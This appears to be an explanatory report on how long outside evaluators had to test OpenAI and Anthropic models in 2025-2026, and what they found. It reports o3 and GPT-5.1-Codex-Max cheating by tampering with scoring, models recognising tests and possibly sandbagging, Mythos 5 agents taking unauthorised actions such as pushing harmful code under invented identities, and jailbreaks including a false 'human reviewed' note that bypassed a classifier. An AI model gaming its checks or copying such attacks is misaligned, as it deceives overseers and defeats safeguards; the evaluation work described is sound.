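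## METR's tests of o3 and GPT-5 in 2025

On 11 April 2025, five days before OpenAI released its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days to test its models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had gone through six months of testing. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* quotes one person with knowledge of the o3 tests who called the hurry "reckless".

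OpenAI disputed that it had become careless. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI credited automated tests with much of the time saved. A former employee had also criticised the testing of checkpoints, which OpenAI said were nearly identical to the final models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* also reported the sources' complaint that OpenAI had run its promised misuse tests with fine-tuned models only on older, less capable systems. OpenAI answered that no standard required fine-tuning and that it followed best practice and documented what it did.

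The six months and the "days" are hard to compare because six months is the length of a whole testing programme. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before launch, but miclchen found no published figure for how long any of them had access. Still, one of the newspaper's sources said testers discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months. A test of a few days would probably have missed those unless testers already knew where to look. Automation helps less with such discoveries because someone still has to think of what to try next.

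METR had six days to test o1-preview in September 2024, seven for GPT-4.5 and at least 15 for o3, so its testing time did not steadily shrink either. Even if METR tested o3 until launch day, it must have started by 2 April, nine days before the Financial Times published its story. The newspaper's sources may have been describing other groups or OpenAI's own staff.

METR had seven days with GPT-4.5 in early 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* reports that METR had an earlier checkpoint and ran "quick experiments" in a scaffold optimised for o1. METR estimated a time horizon of about 30 minutes. A scaffold made for another model is likely to cause spurious failures, but METR could compare its results with some internal results that OpenAI shared. Both placed GPT-4.5 between GPT-4o and o1, which makes a badly broken setup less likely. Both sets of tests could still share a fault, and OpenAI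 described its own scores as a lower bound on what the model could do.

### o3 and o4-mini: 15 days or three weeks

OpenAI (2025) reported that METR's work on o3 and o4-mini took 15 days, while METR, as quoted by miclchen, wrote that it took "only three weeks". The figures agree if OpenAI counted working days, though neither wording confirms that it did. If OpenAI counted calendar days, the window held only ten or eleven working days, and METR's three weeks may include time for analysis or writing. On the schedule sketched earlier, 15 working days allow twelve rounds of tuning and eleven allow eight.

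METR tested earlier checkpoints of the two models, and OpenAI again supplied a subset of its internal results with some explanation. METR apparently allowed the models 16 million tokens per attempt on its main suite, compared with 2 million for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The larger budget probably does not explain the better scores, because METR had set the lower limit at a level it expected would not hold back any agent, and Claude rarely came near it.

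METR measured a 50% horizon of about 1 hour 30 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 15 minutes for o4-mini. It had updated its task suite since its earlier measurements, so the o3 figure differs from the 110 minutes the model reached on the original tasks. Both models did better than any other public model, and better than METR had projected from past trends. A result in line with those trends would have given METR some assurance that nothing had gone badly wrong with the measurement, which matters when a tester has little time.

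METR also caught o3 cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, in about 1% of its attempts. In 5 of 24 runs of an AI research task that involved making code run faster on a graphics processor, o3 instead tampered with the scoring, for instance by replacing the timing functions so that they recorded an implausibly short time. METR scored successful cheating as zero. The cheating led METR to consider whether a model might also deliberately underperform, which is known as sandbagging. METR saw no sign of sandbagging in o3's outputs but noted that it might not be visible there, and that reliable detection would probably require access to the model's internal reasoning.

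METR did not think the results pointed to a significant catastrophic risk from o3. But it warned that testing a fully trained model supports only limited assurances, and said that testing during development, testing for sandbagging, and accounting for known elicitation gaps might support stronger ones. OpenAI had published the same warning with GPT-4.5.

### GPT-5: reasoning traces and a checklist

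METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the release on 7 August, according to miclchen's list. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, dates its interim report to OpenAI to 1 August. The two dates span 17 working days, which is consistent with the three weeks stated in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card. OpenAI then had three full working days to act on the report before launch.

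METR assessed whether GPT-5 could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, mislead researchers about its abilities or sabotage their work, or survive on its own after copying itself, which METR calls rogue replication. It judged all of these unlikely. GPT-5's measured time horizon was about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 65 minutes to four and a half hours. Because the model was nearing the top of the task suite, METR also looked for tasks it had never solved, and was confident that the failures were real on at least seven of them. If broken tasks had caused all the remaining failures, the score would have reflected the limits of the suite more than those of the model.

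OpenAI gave METR access to the raw chain of thought in some of the assessments. METR used an automated monitor, built on o4-mini, to read 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. Staff who read some of the reasoning noticed that GPT-5 sometimes recognized it was being tested and changed its approach in response. In one run it correctly identified the exact METR task. METR therefore did not claim that its tests were robust to deliberate failure by a model, but it thought that faking the results without leaving traces would take a large, unlikely jump in ability. The monitor also caught many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Apollo Research also had access to the reasoning, but with a rate limit.

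The other addition was an assurance checklist, a set of questions that METR put to OpenAI about how it had trained the model and what it knew. OpenAI's published summary of its answers, set against the errors that each helps to exclude, looks like this:

| OpenAI's answer | Error it helps to exclude |
|---|---|
| OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities | A low score that comes from suppression in training |
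| Training put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | A clean chain of thought from a model that had learned to leave things out |
| The measured abilities fit the growth in effective training compute | A large jump in ability that METR's tasks failed to register |
| OpenAI knew no reason why the reasoning would be harder to monitor than METR assumed | A monitor that misses sandbagging because the model writes in an unexpected way |
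| OpenAI knew of no technique or internal tool that drastically improved performance | Severe under-elicitation by METR |
| OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results | An unrepresentative test suite |

Effective training compute is the computing power spent on training, adjusted for improvements in the algorithms.

OpenAI's answer about elicitation resembles the second-team check in METR's 2024 protocol. OpenAI's staff were a good choice of second team because they had worked with the model for longer and knew its quirks, but they could answer only for techniques they knew of. The word "drastically" may also exclude important gains. A technique that raised the time horizon by half might not count, although that is as large as the difference between o3 and GPT-5.

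METR thought the background information gave it much more confidence than it had in its previous pre-deployment tests, but that the test came too late to be most useful. The risks it studied could arise while a company uses a model internally or after someone steals it, so a serious finding in July would have come after the best time to take precautions. METR tried to compensate by leaving enough margin that its conclusions should still hold after another improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5.

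### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: two weeks and an inherited conclusion

METR used that margin three months later, when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's successor to GPT-5 for programming work. The evaluation took two weeks, and METR published a log of the access it had:

- 4 November: METR receives an early checkpoint.
- 5 November: it gets a connection that shows the model's reasoning, and sends OpenAI the checklist.
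- 7 November: a second checkpoint arrives.
- 10 November: OpenAI answers the most critical questions.
- 11 November: OpenAI confirms that the second checkpoint is the final one.
- 12 November: OpenAI warns that a bug may have affected this checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests.
- 14 November: METR sends OpenAI a preliminary report.

Unless METR says otherwise, the results in its report date from after the warning about the bug. METR therefore had at most three days to collect the final figures for its preliminary version, though it could add to them until it published on 19 November. The first week was still useful, because by the end of it METR had read failed runs from an early checkpoint and had a working harness. But the two-week window is a poor guide to how long METR could test the model in its final state.

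The new model's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, about 1.2 times GPT-5's. GPT-5's horizon had been 1.5 times o3's, so the new increase was smaller than one METR had already judged to be low-risk. Much of the uncertainty in these numbers comes from the choice of tasks, which affects both models alike, so the ratio is more reliable than either figure. The argument also depends on the new model having no important changes in its architecture, tools or training incentives. For this, METR relied partly on OpenAI's answers, which it assumed to be true without verifying them.

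METR ran several checks on whether it was badly underestimating the model. It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget so far. Part of the increase only offset a limit in OpenAI's interface, which could not return several replies to one request and so made the scaffold use more tokens for each action. The gain beyond 5 million tokens was modest. METR also tried OpenAI's own Codex scaffold and a simple one that automatically condenses the agent's history when it grows too long. Both seemed to do worse than METR's scaffold, although METR could not run them on exactly the same tasks. The estimated time horizon with Codex was under an hour.

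Decisions about scoring mattered more than the number of tokens. A monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and METR's staff confirmed 14 of them. METR also found seven tasks that were broken or ambiguous.

| How METR treated the runs | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Cheating counts as failure (main result) | 2 h 42 min |
| The same, without the seven faulty tasks | 3 h 28 min |
| Cheating counts as success | about 3 h 50 min |
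| Cheating counts as success, without the faulty tasks | about 5 h 15 min |

The 14 runs were about 4% of the total, but reclassifying them moved the time horizon by more than an hour. Classifying them took human judgement, and METR had little time for it after the bug warning. METR thought even the highest estimate was far from concerning, though that estimate's confidence interval reached 17.4 hours.

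METR extrapolated the growth of OpenAI's time horizons over six months, assuming that OpenAI might have had a similarly capable model internally 60 days before release. The 97.5th percentile of the projections was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR believed that most ways of doing the calculation would stay below 20 hours, a level it still considered too low for its catastrophic scenarios. For the current model to reach 20 hours, under-elicitation would have to have understated its time horizon by a factor of seven. This margin shrinks for later dates in the projection, and it does not cover a sudden algorithmic breakthrough, which METR said it could not rule out.

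METR's search for sandbagging was less extensive than with GPT-5. It examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, and its monitor covered 51 of them. The monitor flagged seven, all false alarms. In an earlier trial, it had caught 79% of artificial examples. At that detection rate, finding no confirmed cases in 51 runs gives an upper bound of about 7% on the share of runs in which the model openly reasoned about underperforming. For GPT-5, the bound from 789 runs would be about 0.5% if the monitor used there was equally sensitive. Both calculations assume that a model intending to fail would write this in its reasoning.

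### Can information replace time?

| Model | METR's time | Information beyond the model itself | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 7 days | Some internal results | About 30 min |
| o3 | 15 days or three weeks | Some internal results | About 1 h 30 min |
| GPT-5 | Three weeks | Reasoning in some runs, checklist answers | About 2 h 15 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Two weeks | Reasoning in a small sample, a longer checklist | 2 h 42 min |

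METR had about as long with o3 as with GPT-5 but could say much more about GPT-5. It had no good way to look for sandbagging in o3, whereas for GPT-5 it had hundreds of runs with visible reasoning and a statement about how OpenAI had trained the model. It also extended its conclusions about GPT-5 to the next round of development. The comparison isn't controlled, since by the summer METR was also more experienced and had changed its methods. Even so, another month with o3 under the same terms would not have told METR whether OpenAI's training had taught the model to hide its reasoning, a question someone at OpenAI could answer in a sentence.

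Outside testers use some of their extra time to rediscover what the developer already knows. Finding a prompt or tool that raises the score may take them several rounds of tuning. For GPT-5, OpenAI assured METR that it knew of no such technique. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it assured METR that it had shared any it knew of, which is more useful because METR can then try them.

Information does little to address spurious failures inside METR's own harness, and it doesn't narrow the confidence interval around the time horizon, which spans a factor of four for GPT-5 and nearly five for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Only more and longer tasks would narrow it, and METR had very few that take a person over 20 hours. It gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max two of these, a stargazing planner and a text adventure game. The model failed all five attempts at each, as GPT-5 had, though it made notably more progress in one attempt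 at the planner. A model with a true success rate of 45% on a task would still fail all five attempts about one time in twenty.

Developers also need time to answer an evaluator's questions. In November, METR waited five days for the most critical replies, about a third of its window. METR had covered sabotage inside AI companies for GPT-5 but left it out of the November assessment, partly because a convincing answer might need much deeper collaboration with the developer. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) argued that outsiders need deep access to internal systems to check whether a model has merely learned to evade monitoring.

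The checklist thus lets a tester trust the developer instead of doing some of the work, which can save weeks if the developer is honest. But if the developer is mistaken or has not checked, the tester's assessment will contain the same error, and METR had no independent way to find out.

### Independence and the right to publish

METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the report. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI was checking for confidential material and would leave its conclusions about risk alone. METR said the review did not lead it to change its conclusions or tone. It also said that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

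Contract extracts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) show that testers need written approval before they publish, and that confidential information includes the outputs of models that are not yet public. One extract makes an exception for results from a version that OpenAI has released to everyone. METR likewise said it could freely publish any part of its work that depended only on access the public now has.

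That exception covers the time horizon, which METR can measure again after launch, but not the raw reasoning or the checklist answers. These made the GPT-5 assessment stronger than the o3 one, so OpenAI could have withheld the most important evidence. The public also sees less of this evidence than METR did. Sato said METR had redacted details and exact wording from the checklist, some longer extracts of reasoning, and some context about the interim report from its GPT-5 report. He said the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions.

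OpenAI offers payment to all its outside assessors, but METR declines payment for this work, according to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. It does accept free access and tokens from the companies it evaluates, which it also uses for its research and engineering. METR is funded by donations, and its conflict-of-interest policy commits it to disclosing conflicts it cannot remove. But it still depends on the companies' goodwill for early access to their next models, which is a bigger problem than money.

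The terms had improved since METR's first tests of GPT-4 and Claude. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR asked people not to describe those early tests as audits. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and no one had formally expected those findings to influence a release.

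## Testing windows for Anthropic's models in 2025 and 2026

Outside testers of Anthropic's Claude models usually had a week or less, based on the windows that Anthropic and the testers published and miclchen collected. By comparison, METR had two to three weeks with each OpenAI model it reported on in 2025, from o3 onwards. The table also gives estimates of the maximum number of weekdays in each window and the number of tuning rounds that fit into them. The estimate of rounds uses the schedule sketched earlier, which sets aside three days for connecting the harness, checking and reporting.

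| Model and release | Tester | Published window | Weekdays, at most | Tuning rounds, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week, from 22 September | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo | Less than a week | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | Eight days, from 13 November | 6 | 3 |
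| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | One week | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | Three working days | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | One week | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo | Checkpoints on 24 and 26 January, length not stated | 8 | 5 |

The eight days for Opus 4.5 probably include a weekend, because testing began on a Thursday and eight working days would have lasted until launch day. Anthropic acknowledged that it had given the testers of Sonnet 4.5 "fairly short notice". Every window in the table is shorter than half the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice.

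UK AISI's testing dates are public because Anthropic published them. In January 2026, a parliamentary question asked whether the institute had received the same early access to the latest OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta models as it had to Google's Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, replied in a written answer (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) that the government does not give a running commentary on the models it is testing.

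### What testers could conclude in a week

METR published its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 4 April 2025, more than a month after the launch, and called the evaluation preliminary. It found no significant evidence of dangerous autonomous capabilities, but the model performed impressively on some of the AI research tasks. The second finding is firmer than the first, because METR had little time to fix its scaffold, the software that lets a model act as an agent. A flawed scaffold can hide what a model is able to do.

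Apollo saw low rates of deception when it tested Sonnet 4.5, but could not rule out that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the tests. For Opus 4.5, CAISI's week included at least two to three days of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weak points. That is long enough to find an easy way past a safeguard, but failed attacks over a few days are little evidence of what a patient attacker could do in a month.

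UK AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6. On the schedule above, the team would connect its harness on the first day, run the full suite that night, and spend the other two days checking and reporting, which leaves no time to tune the scaffold. Such a test can still reveal a new ability, and it can compare the model with its predecessor if the team gives both the same tasks in the same scaffold. But an unchanged score would be hard to interpret because the team tuned the scaffold for the older model. METR ran into this problem with DeepSeek-R1.

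Anthropic launched Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 within 129 days. UK AISI's testing windows for the three models totalled at most 14 weekdays, about a seventh of the 98 weekdays between its first day with Sonnet 4.5 and the launch of Opus 4.6. During the rest of that time, its staff could still practise on the versions already on sale.

### Apollo's decision on Opus 4.6

Apollo tests whether a model will lie, hide its actions or work against its instructions to pursue another goal. It puts the model in a staged situation, such as an office task in which the model comes across a plan to replace it, and examines the model's actions and reasoning.

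Apollo received a first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another on Monday 26 January. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model very often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo therefore thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which it expected would take significant time to develop. It decided not to give a formal assessment "at this stage".

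Such remarks can greatly weaken the evidence from a test. If a tester runs 100 staged scenarios and the model takes them all for real and deceives nobody, the formula for a run of failures gives a 95% upper bound of about 3% on its rate of deception. If the model remarks in 80 of them that this is a test, only the other 20 resemble ordinary use, and the bound rises to about 14%. Even that figure assumes that the model writes down every suspicion. Recognition can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that takes a scenario for fiction may misbehave as part of the story.

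Two kinds of experiment could help to show whether a model that behaves well in tests would also behave well outside them. A team can rewrite its scenarios until the model stops remarking that they look like tests, though it must then find out whether the model has stopped noticing or has only stopped saying so. With access to the model's internal activations, a team can also weaken whatever in them represents being in a test and see whether the model behaves worse. Both take several rounds, because a team needs to see how the model responded to one change before deciding on the next. Apollo would have had time for five rounds if it had worked every weekday from the first checkpoint until the launch, but it has indicated that its actual window was shorter.

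Apollo could have published a heavily qualified result, as it had for Sonnet 4.5 four months earlier and as METR had for o1-preview. A partial result gives the public some information, but a list of scenarios in which nothing went wrong, printed in the developer's own safety report, is easy to mistake for evidence that the model is safe. Apollo had reason to think that its list would mean almost nothing. The system card included Apollo's central observation anyway, so readers lost little from the refusal. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February without the assessment.

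### From Mythos Preview to Opus 5.5

Anthropic judged its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, too dangerous for general release. METR tested an early version in March 2026. According to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, UK AISI was the only organisation outside the United States with access to judge the model's safety when Anthropic announced it in April. The institute published its evaluation within a week. In June, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with early access to both Mythos and Fable, its sister model for the general public, as recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The minister did not say how many days the institute had.

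After Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the next Claude model on METR's list of evaluation reports is Opus 5.5, on 22 September 2026. In the seventeen months between, METR published four reports on OpenAI models. It lists the Opus 5.5 evaluation as a partnership, meaning that Anthropic was involved, and published it on the day Anthropic launched the model. METR must therefore have had the model earlier, since an evaluation of this kind takes at least days, and it had to finish the testing, writing and checking before the release. Users could read an outsider's findings from their first day with Opus 5.5, which they could not do with 3.7 Sonnet.

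### The dispute over Mythos 5.1

UK AISI apparently did not test Opus 5.5 before its launch, and it had already missed testing Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September to approved partners only. Ticong (2026) explains in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Mythos 5.1 and the generally available Fable 5.1 share one underlying model, but Mythos lets vetted researchers do sensitive cybersecurity and biology work that Fable blocks. The institute could presumably query Fable 5.1 after the launch like any other customer, but the blocks would have hidden the abilities it wanted to measure.

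This was the first time that Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which summarised a Financial Times report. The two sides explained it differently:

- Anthropic told the institute that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. It declined to comment to the Financial Times. A week earlier, it had said that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad.
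- The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that his staff still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes his letter.
- In private, British officials feared that the institute would stop receiving the most advanced models. Some suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to hold this one back, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the same Financial Times story.

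Anthropic's explanation is incomplete. Ticong points out that UK AISI tested the previous version, Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had also limited it to selected American organisations after a US government review.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, links the request to Opus 5.5 and to two OpenAI models launched on the same day. Neither company replied when Kelly asked for confirmation. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request makes the officials' suspicion about Mythos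 5.1 more plausible, though neither Anthropic nor the White House has confirmed that the request covered that model.

A senior US official defended the request by saying that the companies were American and that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model. The White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. The concern is serious for models that can break into computer networks, because each additional group with access is another place a model could leak from. The British government answered that the risks cross national borders, so a model that threatens American systems also threatens British ones.

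Testing one after the other also takes longer. The US and UK institutes had tested the October Sonnet and o1 together. If a developer has a checkpoint ready ten weekdays before launch and both institutes start immediately, each has ten days, enough for seven rounds of tuning. If the UK institute has to wait while the US institute takes five days, it has five days left, enough for two rounds. Any delay in the US review shortens the UK test further, unless the developer moves the launch.

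UK AISI had a particular reason to want to test Mythos 5.1. Weeks before the launch, it had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in 10 of 122 test runs, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of those actions. In one case, an agent tried to slip harmful code into a public software project and used invented identities to win over a maintainer, but a human rejected the code. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developer's cyber safeguards, and it said the setup did not reflect commercial use. Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations while it tightened its controls. In its own simulations, Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs with Mythos 5.1, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5, but it cautioned that the simulations do not predict real-world behaviour.

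UK AISI could not check this improvement before the release. Its original test, of 122 runs, found a rate of unauthorised behaviour of about 8% across the models tested. If the rate for Mythos 5.1 had fallen in the same proportion as in Anthropic's simulations, to about 3%, the institute would have needed some 320 runs with each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Repeating the original test would probably not have shown whether the rate had fallen.

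The US government reversed its position in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). On 12 October, Narayan announced that the institute would keep its early access. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Narayan had lobbied for the reversal. He said he was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models, but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

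The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that the only model the minister named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The institute was testing it during Google's staged release, when some outsiders already had the model but the public did not. Developers may find a staged release convenient for outside tests because a model can stay with a small group for weeks, but tests at that stage come too late to catch a problem before the first users do.

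In December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), wrote to a parliamentary committee that the company looked forward to continuing its work with UK AISI. Her letter did not mention Mythos 5.1. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that Anthropic has also told British MPs it would withdraw a model if UK AISI or the intelligence services brought convincing evidence that it was dangerous. UK AISI would struggle to gather such evidence about a model it had never received.

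The EU got access to Anthropic's models later than Britain did. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, and still had no access to Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

### Testing safeguards over several versions

Both governments had meanwhile worked with Anthropic on its safeguards over a longer period. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how initial consultations grew within a year into access at various stages of development. Testers mainly studied classifiers, separate programs that monitor a conversation and block dangerous content. They attacked several versions of these classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release.

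Anthropic gave the testers versions of the model ranging from unprotected to fully guarded, so they could develop an attack on the unprotected one and then refine it against each layer of protection. They also received helpful-only models, descriptions of how the safeguards worked, lists of known weaknesses, and the classifiers' scores as they attacked. An attacker can use a score to see whether a failed attempt came close. Without it, the attacker sees only that the system blocked the message, and has to guess which change to try next.

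Some of the weaknesses the government teams found were simple. Testers could get past an early classifier entirely by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the content. Other attacks took more skill, such as a universal jailbreak (a single method that works for many harmful requests) that disguised the exchange so that the usual detection missed it. Anthropic redesigned the safeguards in response, because a patch for this one method would not have stopped similar ones. The teams also built software that improves attacks automatically, and used it to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

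Anthropic concluded that single evaluations are useful but that sustained work lets outside teams learn a system well enough to find more complex weaknesses. The company has an interest in presenting the partnership as a success, and it did not compare the teams' findings from their first week with their later ones. Narayan gave a similar account for the British government in March 2026, telling Parliament that UK AISI's testing had found many weaknesses that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers fixed before release.

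The partnership did not lead to longer testing windows for new models. Anthropic published its account of the partnership on 12 September 2025, and ten days later it gave UK AISI an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, a week before the launch.

### What carries over to the next model

Attacks on safeguards often carry over from one model to the next. A developer tends to keep and improve its classifiers between models, so testers can replay their best attacks on the first day. Attacks on the model itself can also last. UK AISI's jailbreak for the June Sonnet, for example, worked on the October Sonnet. In this kind of testing, a team that knows the system may find more in three days than a newcomer could in three weeks. If its attacks fail, though, the result is less informative, because the developer may have patched those methods and left others open.

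Capability tests benefit less. A returning team saves about a day because it already has its accounts, contracts and a working harness. With Opus 4.6, that day would have given UK AISI time for one round of tuning in its three working days, instead of none. But the team must still find out how the new model fails. A tester who sees several checkpoints during training can spread this work over months and use the final window to confirm that nothing has changed. Late changes can be large, though. UK AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview about a month after the first, and it did better on the institute's cyber tests (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Continuing access let the institute see that its earlier result had gone out of date within about a month.

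Experience with earlier models helped Apollo least. It had tested Sonnet 4.5 four months before Opus 4.6 and found that the model could recognise its tests, but it still had no experiments ready that could get around this problem. Reusing scenarios may make the problem worse, because descriptions of them can end up in the training data of later models. Apollo might have been ready if it had spent those four months building new scenarios with the public version of Sonnet 4.5, but it would still have needed time with Opus 4.6 to check that the new model did not recognise them as tests.

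## UK AISI's cyber tests at different token budgets

UK AISI's cyber results for Mythos Preview rose between April and May 2026, after the institute received a newer checkpoint. A score can also rise without a change to the model if the tester allows more tokens per attempt. In 2026, UK AISI published results for the same models at budgets from 2.5 million to 100 million tokens, so readers can estimate how much testing at a small budget understates a model's ability.

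### The tests and their budgets

UK AISI's narrow tasks come from the suite of hacking challenges it ran on the October Sonnet and o1. The suite had grown from 47 tasks to 96 by July 2026, though most published figures cover a subset of 70 to 78 tasks. The tasks have four difficulty levels, and the highest, expert, assumes at least ten years' experience.

The harder test, The Last Ones, is a cyber range that simulates a company network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, faces no active defenders and is not penalized for setting off alarms. A completed attack is therefore evidence only about weakly defended networks.

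In UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026), the budget was 2.5 million tokens per attempt for the two easier levels of narrow task, 50 million for the two harder ones and 100 million for the cyber range. These budgets allow fewer actions than their size suggests, because the agent's software resends the history to the model before every action and those tokens count each time. If the history averages 100,000 tokens, a budget of 2.5 million allows 25 actions, 50 million allows 500, and 100 million allows 1,000. When the history grows too long, the software replaces the older part with a summary.

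Testers don't need a separate run for each budget. They can run every attempt with the largest budget and record how many tokens it had used when it succeeded. The score at any smaller budget *t* is the share of attempts that had succeeded by then:

*S*(*t*) = (number of attempts that succeeded within *t* tokens) / (number of attempts)

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) plots such curves for up to 12 models on seven sets of tests, including UK AISI's narrow tasks and The Last Ones. Most of the team works at the institute. The method assumes that an agent would have acted the same way with a smaller budget, which may be wrong if the agent knows its limit and hurries.

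### The effect on the narrow tasks

In March 2026, UK AISI and the security company Irregular reported that recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual in the field. In UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. UK AISI's later *More compute, more capability* estimates 80% time horizons for the same models at two budgets. The table shows these estimates alongside McFadyen and colleagues' results from other fields.

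| Test | Smaller budget | Larger budget | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow cyber tasks, one recent model | 2.5 million | 50 million | 80% horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours |
| Narrow cyber tasks, strongest models | 2.5 million | 50 million | 80% horizon from about 2 hours to 14 hours |
| FrontierMath, 12 mathematics problems | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software repairs | 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 points |
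| HealthBench, medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 points |

A token budget twenty times larger made the cyber horizons six or seven times longer. The 14-hour estimate is the less certain of the two, because it comes from a fitted curve extended past the longest task in the suite, which takes a human 12 hours. UK AISI had written in May that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates were too high for it to calculate horizons. It may be safer to say only that the horizon is longer than the suite can measure.

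The gain from a larger budget also depends on the starting budget. McFadyen and colleagues found almost no gain on SWE-Bench Pro above 16 million tokens, and METR found only a modest gain beyond 5 million when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But UK AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%. More tokens help most when an agent can check its own work and try again. HealthBench consists of questions, and a model that doesn't know an answer can't run an experiment to find it.

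On the cyber tasks, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points to the success rate. UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. Plotted on a linear scale, such a curve seems to level off long before it does, because going from 45 million to 50 million tokens adds less than one point, while doubling from 50 million to 100 million would add about five.

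UK AISI attributes the steady rise to differences in task length. For each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, it compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a skilled person would need. Token use grew roughly as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs 1.6 to 2 times the tokens. A one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, and an hour-long task takes millions. Each increase in the budget therefore brings longer tasks within reach.

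But the relation is only approximate, and newer models can do better than it predicts. Mythos Preview completed all six of UK AISI's tasks of eight hours or more in every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens, so a larger budget could not have raised its score on those tasks.

### Had the curves flattened at 50 million tokens?

None of the ten models that McFadyen and colleagues compared on the narrow tasks had flattened at the largest budget. Their test for flatness looks at the last doubling:

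*g* = (*S*(cap) − *S*(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

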